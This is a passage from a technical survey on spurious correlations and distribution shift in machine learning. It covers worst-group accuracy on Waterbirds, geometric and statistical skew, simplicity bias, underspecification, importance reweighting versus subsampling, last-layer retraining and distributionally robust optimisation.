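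D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this kind of failure structural in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They describe a medical case that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019, in which a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the best predictor under $P$ has to use the ink. But the network is meant to help doctors reach that judgement, before anyone has drawn on the skin.

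### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard benchmark for the second problem is Waterbirds, introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The label is "waterbird" or "landbird" and the background is water or land, so there are four groups. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. The bird alone determines the label, so a classifier can be perfect without using the background.

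Average accuracy says little about such a small group. If a model got every waterbird on land wrong, its average at the training proportions would fall by only 1.2 percentage points. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy. If group $g$ has $n_g$ test examples, this is

$$\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf 1[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with ERM. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy was also well below average accuracy on the celebrity photographs (41.1% against 94.8%) and on MultiNLI (65.7% against 82.5%), a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In MultiNLI, the spurious features are words such as "never", which are common in the contradictory sentences.

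Later papers report similar worst-group accuracy for ERM on Waterbirds but very different averages, mainly because the test set has a different mix of groups from the training set and papers weight the groups differently. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an average of 98.1% with groups weighted by their training proportions and 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally, while worst-group accuracy is 70.7%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from 2023 as its ERM baseline, with an average of 84.1% and worst-group accuracy of 69.1%.

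The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but it did not learn a rule that worked on new images of waterbirds on land. This is compatible with the ERM guarantee, which concerns average accuracy over all images. Even for a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% probability that training accuracy is within 2 points of true accuracy for 4,795 images, but only within 18 points for 56. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit every image, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average but 6.7% on the worst group.

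The network may still detect the bird. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Izmailov and colleagues that plain ERM can produce robust internal features, which selective reweighting then uses.

### Geometric skew

To find out why training would use a background that it doesn't need, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks that they made as easy as possible. In these tasks, a stable feature fully determines the label and has the same distribution in training and test. A spurious feature takes only two values in training and, given the label, is independent of the stable one. The classifier is linear and predicts the sign of $w_{\text{inv}} x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} x_{\text{sp}}$,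 where $x_{\text{inv}}$ is the stable feature and $x_{\text{sp}}$ the spurious one.

In the simplest such task the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $x_{\text{inv}} = y$. The spurious feature equals $y$ in a fraction $p$ of the training examples (the majority) and $-y$ in the rest (the minority). If a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually converges to the direction of the max-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Here the conditions are

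$$w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad\text{(majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad\text{(minority)},$$

and the smallest weights that satisfy them are $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. The classifier ignores the spurious feature, whether $p$ is 0.6 or 0.99. So a spurious correlation is not enough to cause the failure.

This example lacks variation in difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues fitted max-margin classifiers to MNIST digits and found that fitting more training examples required larger weights. They suspect the reason is that larger samples contain more rare, hard cases. A small minority group contains few of these cases, so classifying it takes smaller weights than classifying the whole training set. They call this difference a geometric skew.

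To see its effect, suppose that the hardest majority example has $y x_{\text{inv}} = 0.2$ and the hardest minority example has $y x_{\text{inv}} = 1$. The conditions become

$$0.2\,w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1.$$

A classifier that ignores the spurious feature needs $w_{\text{inv}} = 5$. The max-margin classifier uses both features because this allows smaller weights, about 1.67 on the invariant feature and 0.67 on the spurious one, with a norm of only 1.8. A test example that is as hard as the hardest majority example but has the opposite background scores $0.33 - 0.67 \approx -0.33$, so the classifier gets it wrong.

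The general theorem compares two classifiers that use only the stable feature. Let $r$ be the length of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the length needed for all the data. Then

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac1r - 1.$$

As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the spurious feature then changes the score by about 2, enough to turn a correct score of 1 into a wrong one. As the correlation disappears, $r$ approaches 1 and the spurious weight approaches 0.

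A similar effect can occur without any visible correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of the photographs in a cats-and-dogs dataset blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When all the test photographs were green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 20 points. They attribute the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between the colour channels.

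### Statistical skew

In the simplest task, where $x_{\text{inv}} = y$, the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. But gradient descent reaches that classifier only in the limit, and real training stops long before then.

At the start, every example has the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of $yx$. That average is 1 for the stable feature and $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ for the spurious one. With $p = 0.9$, the spurious feature gets 80% as much weight as the stable one. Later steps reduce this ratio very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls.

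The exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$ makes it easy to work out how slowly. The spurious weight stops growing when the higher loss on each minority example balances the larger number of majority examples:

$$p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}} = (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is about 1.1. The stable weight keeps growing, but only like the logarithm of the training time $t$. The ratio of the spurious weight to the stable one falls to 0.1 after about 100,000 units of time and to 0.05 after about 6 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in all their easy tasks, when there is no geometric skew, the spurious feature's share of the score shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, and that it shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

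The classifier still gets these four points right despite the leftover weight. That weight causes errors if the spurious feature becomes much stronger at test time, or if the stable feature is weak in some examples.

To isolate this statistical skew in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, adding a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same. On both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than those trained on the balanced data.

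In these easy tasks, a linear model relies on the spurious feature only if at least one of the two skews is present. In harder tasks, it may rely on the feature for other reasons.

### Simplicity bias

One such cause is that the spurious feature may be simpler than the stable one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A feature on which one cut separates the classes is simpler than one on which the classes alternate in bands.

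In one experiment they stacked two pictures in each image, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a car or a truck below. A 0 always appeared above a car and a 1 above a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. They then trained four standard architectures on the stacked images and tested them with either the vehicles or the digits replaced at random. Replacing the vehicles had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, but replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

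Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones predict the label better. In a second experiment, Shah and colleagues built synthetic data with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and many complex features that each predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on the complex features alone reached 100% on test data. With the simple feature added, they relied on it exclusively and scored about 95%. Relying on the digits could still be a sensible use of the data, since they were perfectly reliable in training, but that explanation doesn't fit this result. The bias here raised the risk even under $P$, so minimising $R_P$ more faithfully would have helped, whereas in Colored MNIST it would not.

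Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious features in real data are the simple ones. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer on one artificial dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined simplicity bias and established it more thoroughly for such networks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, object to equating simple with spurious, because which feature is spurious depends on the task. If the task in Colored MNIST were to name the colour, the simple feature would be the right one. They cite evidence that networks favour whichever feature is stronger, and conclude that a model becomes biased only when the stronger feature is spurious.

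### Underspecification

The skews and simplicity bias push training in a predictable direction, but D'Amour and colleagues describe a failure in which the model that training returns depends on chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from $P$ but differ in ways that matter on other distributions.

They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long an infected person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.3 per day could mean $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 5$ days, or $\beta = 1.3$ and $D = 1$ day. Both fit the early data equally well, but about 23% of the population is infected at the peak if people stay infectious for five days,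 compared with about 3% if they stay infectious for one.

To test for the same problem in deep learning, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights, among other things. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones, so choosing the copy with the best validation score would not reliably have picked one that did well on corrupted images. A larger model, pretrained on far more images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but the standard deviation across its copies was still 1.9 points on low-contrast images, compared with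 0.1 on ordinary ones.

Retraining with different seeds can therefore help distinguish the causes. If the cause is a structural conflict like the one in Colored MNIST, every retrained copy should have the same defect, whereas under underspecification the copies fail to different degrees.

D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in a medical model intended for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. They trained ten copies that differed only in how they were initialised before the final stage of training, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

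## Can reweighting or rebalancing the training data repair the failure?

If the training data contain too few of the cases that matter under $Q$, an obvious repair is to make those cases count for more. Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ have densities $p$ and $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ gives

$$R_Q(f) = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,q(x,y)\,dx\,dy = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

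The ratio $w = q/p$ is the importance weight of an example. Averaging the weighted losses over training examples drawn from $P$ gives an unbiased estimate of the risk under $Q$. The estimate is unbiased only if $P$ covers everything that $Q$ can produce. The cat and dog training data contained no photographs with a yellow top-left pixel, so no choice of weights could have made up for their absence.

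Under covariate shift the weight reduces to $q(x)/p(x)$, and under label shift to $q(y)/p(y)$. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed the covariate-shift weight for misspecified models. In the example of straight lines fitted to $y = x^2$, suppose the training inputs are now uniform on $[0,2]$ and the test inputs uniform on $[1,2]$. ERM converges to the line $2x - 2/3$, whose mean squared error on the test inputs is 16/180. The importance weights are 2 on the upper half of the training range and 0 on the lower half, and weighted ERM converges to $3x - 13/6$, with an error of 1/180. The weights matter here because no line fits $x^2$ exactly, so they determine where the errors are small. If the class contained quadratics, both methods would converge to $x^2$.

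Weighting can also correct the structural failure in Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label on 85% of the training images. If each of those images has a weight of $0.5/0.85 \approx 0.59$ and each of the others has a weight of $0.5/0.15 \approx 3.3$, colour carries no information about the label in the weighted data, so the best predictor uses only the shape. But choosing these weights requires knowing that colour is the feature to neutralise.

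The weights are generally unknown. Estimating both densities and dividing them turns small errors in $p$ into large errors in the weight wherever $p$ is close to zero. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, call this approach naive and estimate the ratio directly. The problem is easier for a known list of groups, because the weights depend only on each group's share of the data.

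### The cost in variance

A weighted average is noisier than an ordinary one, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. If all the losses have the same variance, the weighted average is as noisy as an ordinary average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples. This number is the effective sample size.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 training examples come from a minority group, and the target distribution is half minority and half majority. The 500 minority examples each get a weight of $0.5/0.05 = 10$, and the 9,500 majority examples each get $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 52,600, so the effective sample size is $n_{\text{eff}} \approx 10{,}000^2/52{,}600 \approx 1{,}900$. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the weighted average with $n_{\text{eff}}$ in place of $n$, so the 95% margin of error for a single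 model fixed in advance widens from 1.4 percentage points to 3.1. With a 1% minority, the effective sample size would be only about 400. Giving equal weight to the four groups in Waterbirds reduces its 4,795 training images to an effective 652.

Another way to balance the two groups is to discard 9,000 of the majority examples, which leaves 1,000 examples in total. By this measure, reweighting uses the data nearly twice as well, but discarding often works better for large neural networks.

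### Models that fit every training example

The effective sample size describes how well the weighted average estimates a given model's risk. It does not show whether the weights will change the model that training returns.

When an overparameterised model fits the training data exactly, its squared loss is zero on every example, and reweighting leaves it at zero. The weighted and unweighted empirical risks therefore have the same minimisers, as long as all the weights are positive. There are usually infinitely many minimisers, and the optimisation procedure determines which one training reaches.

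In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that the weights often don't affect this either. They define generalised reweighting as any method that repeatedly updates the model to reduce a weighted average of the training losses, where the weights may change from step to step. This includes ERM, which uses equal weights, and Group DRO, which raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

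The argument is simplest for a linear model $f(x) = \langle\theta, x\rangle$ with more parameters than training examples. Each step of gradient descent on the squared loss is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\left(\langle\theta^{(t)}, x_i\rangle - y_i\right)x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i^{(t)}$ is the weight of example $i$ at step $t$. Whatever the weights, the step is a linear combination of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The total movement away from the starting point is therefore one too. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, so training that reaches zero loss must end there.

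For example, take a model with three parameters and two training examples, $x_1 = (1,0,1)$ and $x_2 = (0,1,1)$, both with label 3. Any $\theta$ of the form $(3-c,\,3-c,\,c)$ fits both. But training that starts from zero can only reach points of the form $a x_1 + b x_2 = (a,\,b,\,a+b)$, of which only $(1,1,2)$ fits both examples. If the second example has ten times the weight of the first, training fits it sooner but still ends at $(1,1,2)$.

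Zhai and colleagues also prove that the loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and the weights settle at positive values. They checked the result on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, using a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

The result extends to very wide neural networks. Each parameter in such a network moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the parameters. The same argument then applies, with the gradient of the output at the start of training in place of the input $x_i$. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted and ERM networks shrinks to zero on every test input of bounded size.

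### Classification, and ways around the theorem

With the logistic loss, the usual cross-entropy for two classes, no finite parameters bring the loss to zero. Instead, the parameters of a linear model keep growing while their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this process for importance weighting in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and Zhai and colleagues proved that example weights that change during training don't alter the limit either.

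A short calculation shows why. Let $s$ be the score that the model gives an example on the correct side. For large $s$ the logistic loss is close to $e^{-s}$, and

$$10\,e^{-s} = e^{-(s - \ln 10)}.$$

Multiplying an example's weight by ten has the same effect as lowering its score by 2.3. This matters when scores are around 3 but becomes negligible as they grow without limit.

If the loss has a heavier tail and falls like $1/s$, multiplying an example's weight by ten is equivalent to dividing its score by ten, and this effect does not fade as scores grow. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2022 result that, for linear classifiers, such polynomially tailed losses make the limit of training depend on the weights. They also cite methods that require larger margins on small groups. Multiplying a group's scores by a constant changes the classifier that training converges to, while adding a constant changes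 only the path of training.

The theorem applies to training that continues until the model fits the data, so regularisation and early stopping can avoid its conclusion, but a weak penalty is not enough. For wide networks under squared loss, Zhai and colleagues show that if the training error falls below $\epsilon$ despite the penalty, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$. In the six-image experiment, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 left the three methods with the same parameters. A coefficient of 10 gave them different parameters but also kept the training loss from reaching zero.

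Experiments on ordinary networks had already shown the effect that the theorem explains. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with class weights from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they had no clear effect. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Networks trained with the same class weights but different random seeds agreed about as often, at 78%.

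The result held even when the classes were not perfectly separable in reality. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and the networks still fitted all of them, while the importance weights still had little effect.

Weight decay restored some of the influence of the importance weights, but dropout, another common regulariser, did not. Dropout switches off random units during training and does not penalise large parameters. With weight decay, however, the size of the correction depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on $q/p$. Importance weights that are correct for the target distribution can therefore have too small an effect, and the importance-weighting formula does not determine how strong the penalty should be.

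Training can also take a long time to reach the limit. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that it classified as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A practitioner who stops after three or four epochs will see the weights make a difference, but the size of that difference depends on when training stops.

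### Discarding majority examples

The theorem does not cover discarding an example, which gives it a weight of zero. Discarding removes one of the inputs from the sum in each update and one of the conditions the final model must meet, so it can change the result even when training continues to the limit.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches across model sizes in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. On the celebrity photographs (CelebA), they weighted the groups equally and trained networks of increasing width. The narrowest could not fit the training data, and its error on the worst group was 25.6%. Wider networks had lower average error, but once they fitted every training image, their error on the worst group exceeded 60%.

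Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the examples that a model has to memorise, that is, fit using their individual noise. Suppose that, in the 10,000 examples with a 5% minority, the spurious feature gives the wrong label on exactly the minority, while the stable feature is noisy and gives the wrong label on 10% of every group. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorise 500 examples, and one that uses the stable feature has to memorise 1,000. Memorising more examples takes larger parameters, and gradient descent tends to find solutions with small ones, so the trained model tends to use the spurious feature. Reweighting does not change either count. Discarding majority examples until 500 remain in each group leaves the count for the spurious feature at 500 but reduces the count for the stable feature to 100.

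They prove a version of this for a linear model with many noise features. When the minority is very small and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the stable one, the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. Without the noise features, a reweighted model cannot memorise, and it misclassifies less than a quarter of that group.

On CelebA, balancing the groups by subsampling left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, and their average errors were similar (11.1% and 11.3%). With subsampling, larger models did better both on the worst group and on average. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can also help the max-margin classifier when the features have heavy tails, which give a large group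 more extreme examples than a small one. This resembles the geometric skew that Nagarajan and colleagues described.

Subsampling has a smaller advantage when the reweighted model is tuned carefully. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the fall in average accuracy, in percentage points, without early stopping or strong weight decay. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

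| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Fall with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Reweighting groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |

With tuning, reweighting and subsampling perform about equally well. Without strong regularisation, the advantage of reweighting over ERM shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling loses only 1.5 points of accuracy. Subsampling is also faster, at a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33. Idrissi and colleagues add that early stopping makes reweighting resemble subsampling. A sampler that draws equally from every group soon draws all the minority examples, but it may have drawn only some of the majority examples by the time training stops.

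Balancing did little on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 78.0%. Negation words such as "never" occur in only a small share of the dataset's sentence pairs, so the model has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling the six groups to the size of the smallest keeps about 9,000 of 206,000 pairs, which discards most of the data to remove a correlation that affects few of the pairs. Idrissi and colleagues also found that subsampling by class alone, which can discard some of the few examples from the smallest group, did worse than ERM on average.

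All these results depend on knowing the groups, at least in the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 17 points for reweighting and 10 for subsampling.

Some methods estimate which group each example belongs to. A common approach is to train a first model and treat the examples with high loss as the minority, but wrongly labelled examples have high loss too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each training example by how well it matches a small reference set with known groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) uses no group labels. Its method blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained network's prediction changes, on the theory that predictions on memorised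 examples change easily. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of minority images and at most 7.3% of either majority group. Rebalancing with the groups inferred this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true groups. These results come from a single run on one dataset.

Balancing also helps when the spurious feature is the source of the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical notes from two hospitals, one of which deliberately collected notes that mention substance abuse. A classifier can learn to recognise that hospital's style and then overestimate substance abuse there once the hospital returns to ordinary sampling. In the paper's comparison of methods, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline.

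### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn what a bird looks like from the full, unbalanced data, and that only its final layer needs balanced examples. Discarding 95% of the data would seem to make a bird's appearance harder to learn.

A network trained on Waterbirds with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% when the birds were shown against a plain grey background. A second network, trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight when it conflicted with the bird.

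The final layer of such a network is a linear classifier that combines the features computed by the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues discard this layer, keep the rest of the network fixed, and fit a new final layer by regularised logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Fitting the new layer on the original training data worked less well.

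This changes the interpretation of the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in images with a digit above a vehicle. Their networks ignored the vehicle when predicting the label, but may still have learned something about it. When the upper digit agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the training images, Kirichenko and colleagues could identify the lower picture from the network's internal features with high accuracy. When the agreement was 100%, they could still do so if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less accurately if it was a car or a truck.

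Retraining only the last layer has limits. Standard image networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21% to 34%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81%. The Waterbirds networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so the features they used to recognise birds did not come from Waterbirds alone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

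Other researchers reported in 2023 that last-layer retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They found no strong evidence of neural collapse, the first explanation they considered, on any of four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. In neural collapse, the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. They had suspected that large groups would dominate this point and that held-out examples would be unaffected.

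They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the total amount of data constant. Last-layer retraining gave significant gains over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did worse when the held-out set was less balanced. Its accuracy closely tracked that of a whole network trained by ERM at the same ratio, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

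Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains largely to unnoticed balancing. The Waterbirds experiments, for instance, used validation images, which are more evenly divided among the groups than the training images. Last-layer retraining is therefore an efficient way to apply balancing. It needs group labels for only a few examples, but it still needs them or some substitute.

### Weights for data that drift over time

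When a distribution changes gradually, it is natural to group the data by time period and choose how much weight to give older data. In *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025) give period $T+1-k$ a weight $\beta_k$, with the weights adding up to 1, and derive the best weights for predicting period $T+1$.

They assume that each period multiplies the probability of every small region of the data space by a random factor $W^t$. Under this model, the expected excess risk for large samples is proportional to

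$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(W^{T+1} - \sum_{k=1}^K \beta_k W^{T+1-k}\right)^2\right] + \sum_{k=1}^K \beta_k^2\, r_{T+1-k},$$

where $r_t$ is inversely proportional to the number of examples from period $t$. The first term measures how poorly the weighted past matches the next period. The second is sampling noise, and with equally large periods it is inversely proportional to the effective sample size. Recent data usually reduce the first term, but relying on them alone increases the second.

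Three common practices are optimal in special cases. If sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If drift dominates and each period retains a fraction $\varphi$ of the previous period's deviation, the most recent period gets a weight of $\varphi$ and the rest is split equally among all $K$ periods. If each period also reverses a fraction $\theta$ of the previous period's random shock, where $\theta < \varphi$, the weights decay exponentially. With $\varphi = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.6$, for example, the last three periods get 30%, 18% and 10.8%. The decaying weights sum to 75%, and the remaining 25% is spread evenly over a long history.

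Jeong and colleagues either choose a mixture of these three patterns by cross-validation or estimate the weights from how well past averages predicted later ones. The model describes random changes, so one has to remove predictable trends and seasonal patterns first.

They tested the method on American high-school yearbook portraits, using pictures from before 1970 to predict gender in later ones. They kept the features of existing networks and retrained a model on top of them with the new weights. This raised the accuracy of an ERM network from 80.9% to 84.0% and improved ten of the eleven training methods they tried, some only slightly. In forecasts of the next day's volatility for 15 stock indices, the estimated weights did better than pooling or using only the last ten weeks, but only about as well as the exponential weights already common in finance.

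## What changes when the objective is the worst case instead of the average?

Suppose one diagnostic model gets 30% of cases wrong at every hospital, while another makes no errors at half the hospitals and gets 50% wrong at the rest. If each half supplies the same amount of data, the second model has an average error of 25%, so ERM selects it. Its error at the worst hospitals is 50%, so a worst-case objective over hospitals selects the first. If more than 60% of future patients come from the hospitals where the second model does badly, the first model will make fewer mistakes overall. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) note a more extreme case in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, where a model with an average error of 25% could be perfect on three quarters of domains and wrong on every example in the others.

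Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns the preference for the first model into a training objective:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal F}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal U} R_Q(f).$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ contains the distributions the model needs protection against. If it contains only the empirical distribution of the training examples, the objective reduces to ERM. A larger set covers more shifts, but guarding against shifts that never happen may make the model worse on the likely ones. Most versions of DRO use a ball, which contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the training data. The kinds of shift it covers depend on the distance measure.

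### Changing the weights of examples

One family of distances, the $f$-divergences, compares the densities $q$ and $p$ using $\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi(q/p)]$, where $\varphi$ is convex and $\varphi(1) = 0$. Taking $\varphi(t) = t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\varphi(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Such a ball contains only distributions that assign no probability to anything impossible under $P$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the result as a game in which an adversary reweights the training examples to maximise the average loss, within the limit set by $\rho$, and the learner minimises the reweighted loss. The ball therefore covers changes in how common existing kinds of example are, but not shifts that introduce new kinds.

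For a KL ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\eta$ depends on the radius. For a chi-squared ball, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, derive the bound

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal U} R_Q(f) \le \text{mean loss} + \sqrt{\rho}\times\text{standard deviation of the loss}.$$

The two sides are equal unless the adversary would need negative weights to reach the bound. If two models have the same average loss, this objective favours the one whose losses vary less between examples.

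Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the hardest fraction $\alpha$ of examples. It corresponds to an ambiguity set in which no example may have more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, CVaR bounds the average loss on every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the data. Because nobody has to specify those subpopulations in advance, researchers have also tried such objectives for fairness when the data do not record demographic groups.

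For classification, Hu and colleagues found that this kind of DRO often selects the same model as ERM. With the 0–1 loss, the adversary can only move weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, so the worst-case error depends only on the model's average error $e$. It is $e + \sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)}$ for a chi-squared ball and $e/\alpha$ for CVaR, up to a maximum of 1. Both increase with $e$ until they reach that maximum, so the model with the lowest average error also has the lowest worst-case error. With a chi-squared ball and $\rho = 0.25$, the diagnostic model that averages 25% error has a worst-case error of 46.7%, and the one that averages 30% has a worst-case error of 52.9%. DRO therefore selects the first model, as ERM does, even though the hospital example motivated it.

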